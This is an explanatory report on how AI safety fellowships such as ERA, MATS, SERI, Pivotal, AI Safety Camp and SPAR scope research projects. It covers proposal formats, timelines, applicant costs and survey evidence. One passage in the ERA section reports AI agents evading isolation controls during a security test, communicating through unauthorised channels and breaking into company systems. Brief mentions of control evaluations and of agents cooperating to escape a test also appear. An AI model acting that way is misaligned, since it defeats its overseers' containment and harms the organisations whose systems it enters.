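# Project proposals and scoping before AI safety research fellowships

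## What a short fellowship has to settle before research can start

An AI safety research fellowship is a short, usually paid programme in which an early-career researcher carries out one project with an expert's help. AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some fellows run experiments on language models, while others work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how companies and states develop AI. Most programmes last between eight and thirteen weeks, and fellows usually finish by writing up their research and presenting it.

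Before research can start, each fellow needs a question, a method for answering it and an adviser. Fellowship staff use "scoping" to mean narrowing a topic until the question and method fit the available time, skills and resources. Some programmes do this before fellows arrive and others during the first weeks. The timing affects how much research a fellow gets done and how easily they can change direction later.

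The fellow does the research and writes it up. The mentor knows the subject and often works elsewhere. The research manager is on the programme's staff and oversees planning and progress. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, UK, mentors are outside specialists who give feedback in a weekly hour-long call, point fellows to useful sources and advise on where to publish. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its research managers are active researchers and make the final decision on who mentors whom. MATS, a larger programme based in Berkeley and London, divides the work similarly. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, fellows get at least an hour a week with their mentor, and research managers help with strategy and stalled projects.

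A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week provides about ten scheduled hours over a ten-week programme. A fellow who arrives without a research question will use the first few of those hours to find one.

### How much of the programme the choice takes

Two weeks spent choosing a project is 25% of an eight-week programme and 20% of a ten-week one, and both lengths are common. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2025*, for work on reducing suffering in the long-term future, lasted eight weeks. Pivotal (2026) lasted nine. ERA lasted eight weeks in 2025 and has scheduled ten for its round starting in January 2027. MATS ran for ten weeks in autumn 2026 and has planned twelve for the following winter.

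These percentages understate the loss of research time, because fellows also need time at the end of the programme to present their work. ERA expects every fellow to submit a written output and present at a symposium. If this takes two weeks, a fellow who also spent two weeks choosing a project would have four weeks left for research on an eight-week programme, which is half the programme, and six weeks on a ten-week programme. Some programmes fund selected fellows to continue afterwards, but a fellow cannot count on that when planning.

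About two weeks is a realistic time to allow for choosing a project. In the *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* at GovAI, a London research organisation that works on AI governance, fellows had the first two of twelve weeks to explore the field before settling on a proposal with their supervisor. In MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, a ten-week track for people who want to start new organisations or programmes, one mentor sets aside the first one to two weeks for working out what to do, and another wants a concrete project within two weeks.

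Choosing a project can take up much of a short fellowship. Boyd Kane, a MATS fellow from January to March 2026, recalls in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) that Kane's team spent about five of its twelve weeks, or 42%, exploring. Kane thought this was unusual and that other teams normally spent zero to two weeks, though that is one fellow's impression. The team used the time to run small experiments meant to show early whether an idea would fail, and some of what people learn from such experiments carries over into the project they choose.

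### Who chooses the project, and when

In some programmes, such as ERA, the fellow proposes a direction and the programme then finds a suitable mentor. After admitting fellows, ERA's staff use a short onboarding process to learn about each fellow's background, goals and first ideas, then look for the expertise most likely to help. Fellows can suggest mentors, but ERA does not promise a particular one. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university programme on threats to civilisation and human survival, required students applying to its first round to find their own mentor and write a project proposal, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

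In other fellowships, mentors propose the research and fellows apply to work on it. Pivotal (2025) had applicants choose one or more named mentors, and argued that this makes projects "well-scoped from the start" because the mentors have already thought about which research would be most valuable. Applicants could still ask to be matched, but Pivotal said this was no longer its main focus and recommended that those applicants also apply to ERA.

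A programme can also admit people first and settle the project after they arrive, as GovAI does. MATS (2026) told applicants that most of its fellows also work out an independent project with their mentor during the early weeks. They have less to decide than GovAI fellows, because they apply to a stream, which is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, and so already know the general area. How much remains to be decided depends on the mentor. In the MATS track for experimental work, one group of mentors assigns the project's direction outright. Another holds a pitch session, gives fellows about a week to try projects out, and assigns them from the second week.

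### What a proposal contains

A research proposal is a short document in which the writer commits to a question and a plan. SERI's guide for applicants explains each part with examples. SERI also covers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and most of the examples come from those subjects. The advice suits AI projects just as well, since it concerns what one person can do in ten weeks.

The guide is undated but is most likely from 2021. It links to a list of SERI project ideas from 2020. SERI's *Summer Research Internship Stanford Existential Risks* (2021), a call for applications to a ten-week programme, also pointed readers to advice on project proposals and to office hours, both of which match the guide. SERI's fellowship still exists. The 2026 round again lasted ten weeks and was open only to Stanford students, and mentors gave guidance on project design, according to *Stanford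 Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, a notice from CISAC, the Stanford centre that runs it.

SERI asked for fewer than 500 words, covering:

- a research question;
- a methodology, meaning how the applicant will answer the question;
- an argument for why the project will help to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe;
- the applicant's main doubts about the proposal.

People in the field call the argument about risk a theory of change, meaning the steps by which a finding is supposed to reduce a risk. SERI wanted applicants to think about who would use the findings, what those people would decide differently and how the research would reach them. It warned that a project can be relevant to a catastrophic risk and still have little chance of reducing it.

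SERI also set stronger and weaker examples side by side. Four of the pairs deal with problems that any short project faces.

| What SERI looked for | Stronger example | Weaker example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible in ten weeks | Build toy models (deliberately simple ones) of bargaining in a crisis, to look for ways of preventing rapid escalation | Which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics? |
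| Informed by earlier work | Existing forecasting tools do not give quick feedback, so create and test exercises that do | Which government institutions would better represent future generations? (Several papers already answer this) |
| Specific method | Analyse a named database of climate laws, log which laws refer to a target, then write a program to extract useful information | Use "my studies of economics" to answer the question |
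| Clear path to impact | Propose specifications for DNA screening, to make the release of an engineered pandemic agent less likely | How can the social cost of carbon justify the cost of faster emissions cuts? |

The only problem with the pandemic question is its size. A government might employ a whole team on it for years. The crisis bargaining project is smaller, and its end product is clear: a set of models and some account of how they behave. SERI preferred focused work like this to broad overviews, particularly on problems that already have experts.

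SERI expected applicants to let earlier work influence their choice of question and method, not just cite it. One applicant's reading, for example, revealed a gap in forecasting tools, which the applicant set out to fill. Applicants also had to check whether someone had already done their project and, if so, explain what theirs would add. SERI suggested that people new to research start with the Wikipedia article on their topic and its references, then go through the publication lists of relevant organisations.

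The examples are weaker on the path to impact. The DNA screening passage names a product and a danger but not who would adopt the specifications, which SERI told applicants to work out. There is also no example of well-stated doubts, though these are the quickest way for a mentor to see what might go wrong and what the fellow should test first.

### A constructed example

SERI told applicants that ten weeks is not enough to work out how humanity should govern all of AI. Suppose a fellow with some legal training still starts with the question "How should AI be governed?" The fellow, the project and the details below are invented.

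To settle on a question, the fellow first picks one governance tool: rules that require AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. Whether such rules are a good idea is still too broad a question, since the answer depends on costs, enforcement and politics. In a few days of reading, the fellow finds several comparisons with reporting rules in other industries, but none that applies those rules to real AI incidents. The fellow therefore asks which of 20 publicly documented AI incidents developers would have had to report under the reporting triggers used in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity.

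The fellow will take the reporting triggers from one set of rules in each industry, write them as yes-or-no tests and apply every test to every incident. Three triggers from each industry give nine tests and 180 judgements, which is manageable. A second person will independently judge a sample of the incidents to show whether the tests are clear enough for two readers to agree. The fellow allows two weeks for the rules, three for the incidents, one for checking and corrections, and two for writing and presenting, which leaves two weeks spare in a ten-week programme.

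*The argument for reducing risk.* Officials who draft reporting rules have to decide what counts as an incident. If they set the threshold too high, a regulator may hear about a dangerous kind of failure only after it has done great damage. The fellow will write a four-page memo with suggested wording and ask the mentor to introduce two officials who work on such rules. This theory of change is modest and could fail at several points, but it identifies who would act on the findings.

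The main doubts are about relying on publicly documented incidents. These are the ones that somebody chose to reveal or failed to hide, so they may look quite different from near misses inside companies, which a reporting rule most needs to catch. Public accounts may also have too little detail for the fellow to apply the tests. The fellow can check this in two days by trying the tests on five incidents before doing anything else. If the accounts are too thin, the fellow can instead ask what information a report would need to contain, and most of the reading on the three industries will still be useful.

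The final question covers a tiny part of the original one, leaving out whether reporting rules are better than licensing and who should enforce them. But the fellow can start work on the first morning and will know within days whether the plan is in trouble.

### Choosing early means choosing with less knowledge

A fellow who arrives with a proposal like this saves most of the two weeks that GovAI sets aside. But someone still has to write the proposal, and if the programme asks applicants for one, people who never get a place do much of that work. In 2020, SERI had funding for 10 to 20 projects and received scores of detailed applications. Two years later, SERI (2022) expected most people to finish the application in one to four hours.

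The larger difficulty is that fellows have to choose a project when they know least about the field and about how much they can produce in a few weeks. Scoping is hard even for people with more experience. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills that AI safety organisations lack. Its report describes research taste, which includes the ability to scope projects appropriately, as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. A programme that asks newcomers to define a project on their own is giving them the task they are likely to do worst. Help from staff before the deadline, such as SERI's office hours, reduces the problem. Leaving the proposal to a mentor also reduces it, but gives the fellow less say in what to work on.

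Some of the missing knowledge is also hard to get from a distance. Without conversations at MATS, Kane would have pursued two good ideas that were dead ends because other people were already working on them. A literature search would not have found that work because it was still unpublished. Kane had mentors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but learned about it only by chatting with other fellows over dinner.

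## ERA Cambridge: the fellow proposes, then a mentor is found

ERA chooses applicants largely for how they reason and does not require a finished proposal. Much of the scoping happens between the offer and the first day of the fellowship, and fellows have most of the control over their topic.

The fellowship began in 2021 as the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Early fellows worked on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change as well as AI. ERA has concentrated on AI since 2024. Its most detailed accounts of how it scopes projects are from 2023, when fewer than half of its applications were for AI projects.

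### What applicants submit

An older page, ERA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety*, invited applicants who already had a project in mind to send a research proposal, though ERA did not expect this of most people. The others suggested three to five research questions and briefly explained why each was relevant to reducing extreme risks from AI. Either way, the fellow would then work on a proposal with a mentor before the programme began. The page is undated but probably describes the 2023 round, since it takes some of its example projects from that year's AI Safety Camp, another research programme. ERA advised applicants not to build on those examples because other people were probably already working on them.

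ERA used both options to test applicants' research taste. A list of questions takes less work than a proposal and shows whether someone can recognise a problem that matters. It also gives staff and a mentor more influence over the choice. But it shows little about whether the applicant can find a workable method, which is where many first projects go wrong.

ERA's *About the Fellowship* says the first stage of applications for the January 2027 fellowship is mainly short essay questions. ERA planned to interview roughly the top 20% of applicants in late September, then give those it liked most a shorter second interview in early October. It tells applicants that it wants to see how they think through a problem and where they recognise the limits of their knowledge, as well as what they conclude. ERA expected to accept 30 to 35 people, and project ideas come after the offer.

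Even without a full proposal, applying can take a long time. In 2023, ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but the 17 fellows who answered a later survey reported spending an average of 6.8 hours, with a range of one to 20. Nine of them thought the form was slightly too long, and the other eight thought it was about right. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) calls the two-hour limit unrealistic and a mistake.

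Most of this time is spent by people who don't get a place. ERA received 631 applications from 556 people that year and accepted 31 fellows. If each person spent 6.8 hours, applicants spent about 3,800 hours in total, or roughly 120 hours per place. The true figure may be lower, since all 17 people in the survey were successful and may have taken more care than most. Only part of the time went on project ideas, because the form also covered motivation, reasoning and past experience. ERA said it would probably shorten the form slightly. It again estimates about two hours for the 2027 form, which is probably optimistic.

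In 2023, the research manager for each subject interviewed applicants for about half an hour, using questions the applicants had not seen beforehand. The interviews considerably changed ERA's ranking and who got in, even though the written application carried more weight. ERA did not compare either the interviews or the applications with how the projects turned out, so this doesn't show which better predicts good research. Because of the interviews, the research manager who later helped a fellow with scoping had already heard them reason aloud.

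### Between the offer and the first day

Second interviews were in early October and the start date was 18 January, so fellows who received an offer by mid-October had about three months to prepare. Earlier rounds allowed less time. In 2023, ERA sent offers 16 days after its 5 April deadline, just over ten weeks before the 3 July start date given in ERA (2023). ERA's *Apply Now* (2023) set aside April and May for developing projects and finding mentors. The gap was about two months in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024, ERA aimed to make offers around the end of April for a 1 July start, and ERA (2025) promised decisions by late April for a 29 June start.

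In 2023, fellows proposed a topic, developed it into a proposal with a research manager's help, and then made a practical plan with a mentor. The current process begins with what ERA calls "research onboarding" and keeps much the same order. Research managers consider fellows' proposals when choosing mentors, so fellows need at least a draft before they are matched. They can write it after they are accepted, with help from staff.

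Research managers did not always know the fellow's subject. According to ERA, they worked from the fellow's proposal, asked open-ended questions and pointed the fellow to people or material that could help. ERA also recommended scoping a project with six questions, the "Five W's and an H". The table applies them to the invented project on AI incident reporting from the previous section.

| ERA's question | Possible answer |
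|---|---|
| Who should be involved? | The fellow, the mentor, a second person to judge a sample of the incidents, and two officials who will receive the memo |
| What does success look like? | Tests clear enough for two readers to agree on, and a four-page memo with suggested wording for a reporting rule |
| When is the project due? | A finished memo and presentation by the end of week eight, with two weeks spare |
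| Where might the fellow go for help? | The mentor for the regulations and introductions to officials, and the research manager for the schedule |
| Why does this project matter? | A badly drafted rule could leave a regulator unaware of a dangerous kind of failure |
| How should the fellow approach it? | Turn the reporting triggers from three industries into yes-or-no tests and apply them to 20 incidents |

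A research manager can ask all of these questions without being an expert, and a vague answer to any of them is a warning sign. But the list omits two things SERI asked its applicants to cover: whether someone has already done the work, and what the fellow is most unsure about. The first is harder for a non-specialist to check, so checking it depends heavily on finding the mentor early.

Simple questions can still catch serious mistakes. ERA gives the example of a fellow who planned to use an implementation from a software library, but no such implementation existed. A manager who had never heard of the library could have asked whether the fellow had checked that it was there.

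This help took little staff time. Before the fellowship, ERA's research managers reported spending one to three hours per fellow in meetings and one to two hours reading documents to make each project's theory of change clear, or two to five hours in total. That total excludes the search for a mentor and the time the mentor spent adjusting the project's scope. Once the programme was running, weekly meetings took about an hour and a half per fellow each week, including preparation, or about 12 hours over eight weeks.

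ERA's *Join the Team* (2025) advertised for research managers who would each oversee up to 15 projects. At the 2023 rate, 15 fellows would need 30 to 75 hours of help before the fellowship started. A full-time manager could provide that in one or two weeks, but ERA also offered the job part-time, at 10 to 20 hours a week. At 10 hours a week, 75 hours would take more than seven weeks. ERA also wanted every fellow to have an outside mentor before the start date, and made a programme manager responsible for this.

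Fellows also appear to do this preparation unpaid, since ERA's £10,000 stipend is for the ten weeks of the fellowship. Many will still be studying or working another job during those months. How much they can read before January depends on their free time, and those with a demanding job or young children may arrive with little more than the idea they had in October.

A longer gap also gives the field more time to change. In its announcement for the 2027 round, ERA (2026) described an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents got around the controls isolating them during a security test, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A fellow who had decided in May to study whether agents could cooperate to escape a test would have had to rethink the question in July.

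### How early scoping worked in 2023

ERA (2023) gave that year's fellows until the end of the first week to submit a research abstract that included their project's theory of change. Someone who arrived without a question would have had about five working days to find one and explain why it mattered. Fellows presented their progress in week five, then gave a final presentation and handed in their work in week eight.

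The same week included a two-day introductory workshop on the main ideas in the study of existential risk, research methods, how to review earlier work and how to write a theory of change. Some fellows changed their research questions as a result. Others told ERA that the workshop might have changed their projects' direction if they had not already decided on their questions.

This is ERA's most direct evidence that choosing early has a drawback. These fellows learned something relevant to their choice of project in the first few days but felt it was too late to use it. ERA does not report how many there were, and nobody can know whether their new projects would have been better. The drawback may also be smaller now. The 2023 workshop was about existential risk in general and helped newcomers most. Fellows who all work on AI may encounter less in the first week that makes them reconsider.

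A fellow could change the question before handing in the abstract, but the mentor match makes this harder. A fellow who moves from incident reporting to export controls in the first week may find that their mentor knows little about the new subject and have seven weeks left to find someone who does. ERA can sometimes arrange additional advisers, which would help most when the new question is close to the old one.

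Moving the workshop earlier would avoid some of this. Many of ERA's events in 2023 took place online at almost no cost, so ERA could run the introductory talks in the weeks after making offers. Fellows would lose some of the benefit of meeting in person, and people with jobs might struggle to attend, but the talks would come early enough to affect which project fellows choose.

ERA's research managers also found a written theory of change useful when a project pivoted, because it showed where to start again and which assumptions had been wrong. In the incident-reporting project, for example, if public accounts had too little detail, only the first step would fail. The officials would still need advice, so the fellow could look for another way to produce something useful for them. Without a written theory of change, the fellow might drop the whole topic or carry on with poor data.

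Early scoping seems to have made it easier to fix a project but harder to switch to a different one. The evidence that it made fixing easier comes from the managers who gave the help, and ERA did not compare these fellows with any who had no written theory of change.

ERA also found that its talks and workshops tended to help broad projects more than narrow ones. Many fellows wanted more training in the research skills their project needed. On average, fellows rated their gains in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 and their gains in research skills at 7.1. ERA was unsure whether better-targeted events could have helped the more specialised projects in such a short time.

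In their feedback, fellows asked for guidance on setting realistic goals and defining the scope of their projects. Some also said ERA should have had more contact with them before the programme started, though ERA doubted this was feasible with so many fellows. One fellow and their research manager had different levels of ambition for the same project, and an earlier conversation about what success would look like might have revealed this. Some fellows felt that parts of the programme could have been more professional, and one of ERA's examples was the lack of a standard process for approaching possible mentors.

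Most fellows answered ERA's anonymous survey, and the feedback on research managers was largely positive. ERA pointed out that people with more critical views may have been less likely to respond. The testimonials in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* are weaker evidence, because ERA chose which ones to publish. In one, a 2024 fellow says the mentorship helped them rapidly get better at identifying questions that are both impactful and tractable.

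### Whose idea was the project?

ERA fellows are supposed to bring their own ideas, and a 2022 survey gives some indication of whether they did. SERI, CERI and CHERI (a similar programme in Switzerland) asked their fellows the same questions that summer. The three programmes differed in how people applied and in many other ways.

| | SERI | CHERI | CERI (now ERA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Short written answers and an interview, with no project proposal | A one-page project or five possible questions, then an interview and a short reasoning exercise | Essays meant to take about two hours, then an interview |
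| Places and applications | 33 fellows from about 325 applications | 21 from about 80 | 24 from about 650 |
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Where fellows worked | Mostly remotely | Partly in person | Together in Cambridge |
| How fellows got a mentor | Varied widely, sometimes based on the projects fellows preferred | Staff used fellows' preferences and their own contacts | Staff found a mentor before the start, based on the project each fellow wanted to do |

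In a survey halfway through the summer, fellows divided the credit for their project idea between themselves, their mentor and other people. Nearly all the SERI fellows gave themselves less than half, while most CERI fellows gave themselves more than half. A minority of all the fellows surveyed said the idea came mostly from someone other than themselves or their mentor.

Neither SERI nor CERI required applicants to propose a project in 2022, so the published comparison of who deserved credit at the two programs isn't evidence that requiring a proposal makes fellows feel more ownership. CHERI came closest to requiring one, but it wasn't part of the comparison. If the difference between SERI and CERI is real, a more likely cause is that CERI, after selecting its fellows, looked for mentors to suit the projects they wanted to do. CERI also accepted a much smaller share of its applicants, so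 it may have ended up with more people who already had strong ideas.

The difference may not be real, because the numbers are very small. The three programmes had 78 fellows in total, and 50 completed the final survey, the only one that asked which programme they were in. The question about project ideas was in the middle survey. To link the two anonymously, fellows had to create a personal code and enter it in both. Only 29 people's answers could be matched, an average of fewer than ten per programme, and those people may not have been typical.

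Dividing credit for an idea is also a matter of opinion. If a fellow arrives wanting to study incident reporting and the mentor suggests testing existing rules on 20 real cases, the fellow could reasonably claim 80% of the idea for choosing the topic, or only 30% because the mentor turned it into a project. Mentors did not answer the same question, so the fellows' estimates cannot be compared with theirs.

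A larger share of the credit is not necessarily better for the fellow. SERI and CERI fellows divided the credit very differently, but both groups were overrepresented among those who gave their mentor the maximum score for being useful and friendly.

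## Pivotal, AI Safety Camp and SPAR: the mentor or project lead proposes

Until 2025, Pivotal selected fellows first and found them mentors afterwards, much like ERA. Applicants now choose from named mentors who already have a research direction in mind. AI Safety Camp and SPAR, two part-time online programmes, also ask people to join someone else's project, although an AI Safety Camp project lead may be only a little more experienced than the rest of the team.

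### Pivotal reverses the order

Pivotal grew out of CHERI, the Swiss programme in the 2022 survey. Tilman, who works at Pivotal, advertised for research managers under CHERI's name for the 2024 fellowship and under Pivotal's name in later posts.

Pivotal switched to this order, which *Applications Open* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) called "mentor-first", with its sixth fellowship in summer 2025. To get well-scoped projects, it looked for mentors who were working on important open questions and had specific directions a fellow could contribute to. A mentor who joins after fellows are selected may know the subject just as well, but is less likely to have a suitable project ready.

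Pivotal advises applicants who want to be matched to also try ERA. This advice suits people who have their own topic better than people who have no preference among the mentors.

For summer 2026, applicants filled in a main form and a separate section for each mentor they chose. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) expected the main form to take most people under an hour and each mentor's section 15 to 30 minutes (*Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). Shortlisted applicants then did a short video interview, a mentor-specific work task and a personal interview. Pivotal promised decisions by 22 May, 19 days after the deadline.

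Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants. If each applicant spends an hour and a half on the forms, applicants collectively spend about 50 hours per place, compared with roughly 120 at ERA in 2023. But the ERA figure is based on the time fellows reported, while Pivotal's is an estimate that leaves out the interviews and the work task.

### What a Pivotal fellow still has to decide

Fellows arrive with a mentor and a research area, and how much else they know depends on the mentor's topic. For the round that began in February 2026, Pivotal listed one mentor under "Running control evals on more complicated settings". Control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold if an AI model tried to get around them, so this fellow would already know what kind of experiment to run. Other mentors' topics were "Cooperative AI" and "Mechanistic Interpretability", which are whole fields. The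 mentors' profiles help applicants work out what interests them, but a fellow with one of these broader topics may still have most of the scoping to do.

Pivotal seems to expect this. In 2026 its research managers met fellows every week, and Häberli and colleagues list scoping first among the things they help with. The announcement mentions no research proposal between the offer and the first day. Fellows who received offers on 22 May had 38 days until the programme began on 29 June, and already knew their mentor. A mentor with time could use those weeks to agree on a question with the fellow and suggest reading. With a busier mentor, the fellow might not start scoping until the first day, and each week of scoping would take up 11% of the nine-week programme.

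### AI Safety Camp: the plan comes before the team

AI Safety Camp does more of the scoping in advance. A project lead writes a proposal, improves it with the organisers' help and only then recruits a team. Leads of research projects need some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier AI safety programme. They can use someone else's idea if they cite it.

For its January to April 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp asked for first proposals by 28 September 2025 and revised ones by 19 October. It promised at least one call to everyone who applied on time, and planned to ask former leads and a few other trusted people for comments. The organisers judged only the revised version, which let them see how each lead responded to criticism.

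They then published the accepted plans, and leads had until 21 December to choose their teams. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 public projects. The teams started work on 12 January, 15 weeks after the first deadline, and worked for 14 weeks.

The long preparation makes sense because team members work only about 10 hours a week, or 140 hours each over 14 weeks, which equals three and a half weeks of full-time work. The preparation also needs few staff. The ninth edition had 159 participants and two organisers, who set aside October for improving proposals and gave individual feedback on them, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

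The proposal template, which AI Safety Camp illustrates with projects from the ninth edition, has six parts:

| Part | What the lead writes |
|---|---|
| Summary | 50 to 200 words to help readers decide whether to read on |
| Main description | The motivation and the steps involved. Suggested points include the theory of change and its assumptions, the first step, a backup plan, what the project leaves out, and its most and least ambitious versions |
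| Output | What the team will have produced by the end, and how it will share it |
| Risks and downsides | How the project could make the world worse, for example by speeding up AI capabilities |
| Acknowledgements | Who contributed to the proposal, and which people or writing influenced it |
| Team | Its size (normally three to five people, including the lead), the lead's background and weekly hours, any specific roles, and the skills needed |

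The question about the most and least ambitious versions is particularly useful for a short project, because the team then knows what to drop if the work runs late. In the invented project on AI incident reporting, reading the regulations might take longer than planned. The smallest version might apply only the aviation triggers to the 20 incidents, requiring 60 judgements instead of 180. The largest might add a draft rule for officials to try out.

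The camp's template has a section on risks, which SERI's four parts and ERA's six questions leave out. A project can meet its goals and still do harm, and the camp rejects any project that its organisers think will advance AI capabilities more than safety. But like ERA's list, the template has no question about whether someone has already done the work, so leads have to think of that themselves or rely on a reviewer to notice.

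Leads write their proposals for potential team members, so the proposals also serve as job advertisements. Some are very specific. One project in the 11th edition would simulate a market in permits for training large AI models, compare three ways of allocating the permits, and produce code, a short paper and a checklist for regulators. Another would look for ways to give consumers more influence over AI companies. Its lead suggested starting with company scorecards but said the participants would negotiate the plan. The organisers accepted both, so a project can pass the review and still leave its team a lot to decide.

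AI Safety Camp worked differently in 2022, when it offered open problems that mentors had proposed and would supervise. For its 12th edition, the camp intends to examine the assumptions behind each research project more rigorously during applications. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists 29 November 2026 as the closing date for team applications to the coming camp.

### SPAR: choosing from a list of projects

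SPAR's mentors publish short project descriptions, and applicants choose which ones to apply for. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, on subjects including technical safety, governance, biosecurity and the welfare of AI systems.

In one of them, Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio asks whether screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA is likely to keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it. The fellow will study three to five systems for controlling other dual-use technologies, such as explosives or the chemicals used to make drugs, and use their record to judge how well screening is likely to work. Like the project on incident reporting, this one borrows from other industries, but here the mentor has narrowed the project by choosing the question, the kind of evidence and the rough number of cases. The fellow may still have to help decide which systems to study and what counts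 as success.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts leaves much more of the project open. Grace has data from four rounds of a survey of experts on AI progress and invites a fellow to explore the patterns in it and publish the findings. The fellow has to find a research question, but the data already exist, which removes one of the most common reasons first projects fail.

A third listing, from Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, continues a project the mentors began with earlier participants. They want to build a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI agents understand their own situation. A new participant can start from the earlier group's definitions but will probably have less say over the direction.

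### What fellows gain and lose

A mentor who works in a field is more likely than a newcomer to know which questions matter, which methods work and what other groups are doing. That knowledge should prevent some wasted projects, though Boyd Kane's experience at MATS suggests that such mentors can still miss unpublished work.

Selection can also be more accurate when the topic comes first. Pivotal can give applicants a small task of the kind the mentor needs done, while ERA has to judge them on general reasoning because it doesn't yet know what they will work on. In Häberli and colleagues' experience, a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than an applicant's background. A short task is closer to the real work than an essay is, though it won't show how someone copes with weeks of disappointing results.

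The main drawback is that fellows get less practice at choosing problems, and the field seems to be short of people who can do this. In a comment on *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS says he believes the field's size is limited mostly by the supply of research leads who can scope and run useful projects, especially now that so many competent software engineers are arriving.

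The shortage of people who are good at scoping is a reason both to have those few scope projects for everyone else and to train more of them. A programme will train them slowly if its fellows only carry out other people's plans.

AI Safety Camp partly avoids the problem because its leads are learning too. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, replied to Kidd that the camp sets a much lower bar for leads than MATS does for mentors. This lets it run many more projects, though Linsefors acknowledged that leads who learn on the job can cause problems. Kidd said that several MATS alumni credited the camp and SPAR with helping them become research leads. A newcomer could join a project one year, see how its plan works in practice, and propose a project the next. For most people, this probably teaches scoping better than writing a proposal alone, but it takes two programmes instead of one.

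Applicants whose ideas match no mentor's have fewer options. SPAR's long list of projects makes a match more likely, but every project is still one that a mentor wants to study. Applicants with research experience could lead their own project at AI Safety Camp, while those without it would do better at ERA, where fellows bring their own ideas. If mentors proposed the projects at every programme, newcomers would struggle to get help with a question that established researchers had overlooked.

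### No published comparison of before and after

None of these programmes appears to have published a comparison of its projects before and after a change in who proposes them, though Pivotal has published several figures that could be mistaken for one.

Pivotal funds selected fellows to continue their projects for up to six months. In November 2025, it said that about 70% of recent fellows had continued with this funding. An advertisement for the same round, Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, gives 70% as the share of extension applicants who got one. If that is right and some fellows did not apply, fewer than 70% of all fellows continued. For the next group, which finished in April 2026, Häberli and colleagues reported that Pivotal accepted about 90%.

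Both groups started after the change, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with. Extension rates also depend on available funding and who applies. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, since a fellow may want an extension because the project is going well or because it was too big for nine weeks.

Fellows' ratings are available for both periods, and they fell. Pivotal uses a net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending something at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. In its last call for applications before the change, Pivotal reported a score of 88 alongside praise from its 2024 fellows. In April 2026, it reported a score of 64.

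This is weak evidence against the new model. In a group of 25, about the size of Pivotal's recent ones, six people giving an 8 instead of a 9 would lower the score by 24 points. Pivotal has changed in other ways since 2024, and it warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and do not measure research impact. Fellows could also finish projects under the old model. One 2024 fellow described going "from idea development to paper submission", though Pivotal chose which comments to publish.

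Holton and Yagudin, whom the organisers of AI Safety Camp paid to assess it, traced 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions and found eight who had plausibly moved into AI safety research because of the camp. Their results also cannot show whether one way of choosing projects worked better than another, because they pooled the three editions and did not try to judge the quality of the research.

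AI Safety Camp's eighth edition may provide more direct evidence, because the camp published the original proposals of all 14 teams with summaries of what they had done by the end. Comparing the two would show how many teams changed the question they started with.

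## MATS, LASR Labs and CLR: choosing the project during the programme

MATS fellows usually arrive knowing their mentor and general area, and settle on the exact project in the first few weeks. Most applicants for winter 2027 only had to answer short questions about each stream, although MATS said some streams might ask for a longer research proposal. Applicants to the experimental track also took one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill.

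### The research plan comes halfway through

MATS does ask for a written proposal, but has traditionally set the deadline about halfway through the programme, when fellows have already done several weeks of research. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who reviewed the winter 2023–24 round for MATS, describe three parts:

- a threat model, meaning an account of how AI could cause the harm that the project addresses;
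- a theory of change;
- the planned activities and outputs, such as experiments and a paper.

MATS has also asked fellows to explain why they chose the project, how it might fail and what they could do next if it succeeds. It estimated that the plan would take five to eight hours to write, and fellows could include questions they had not yet answered.

This is similar to what SERI asked applicants to write, but a MATS fellow writes it after getting some results. In the invented project on AI incident reporting, the fellow would have finished all 180 judgements by the end of week five. A plan due that week could still change the memo to officials, but it would come too late to correct a bad choice of incidents.

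Ten MATS alumni graded the winter 2023–24 plans. The median score was 76 out of 100, with medians of 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other two parts. Rocket and colleagues conclude that most fellows could develop and present a research plan effectively. The scores are weaker evidence that the fellows had chosen good projects, since a clear plan can describe a project that later fails.

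The plan also affects who can stay on. In that round, MATS based extension decisions on the mentor's endorsement, the plan's grade and whether the fellow had found outside funding. Of the 50 fellows who applied for an extension, MATS had accepted 36 and was still considering two. MATS had designed the plan to resemble an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that paid for many of the extensions, and many fellows reused parts of their plans when applying to the fund. It funded 30 of the 42 who applied.

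By summer 2025, MATS was relying largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan. The format may have changed since. In January 2026, MATS said that the first milestone had "in the past" been a project proposal or research plan, and that reviewers would consider the programme's milestones in general.

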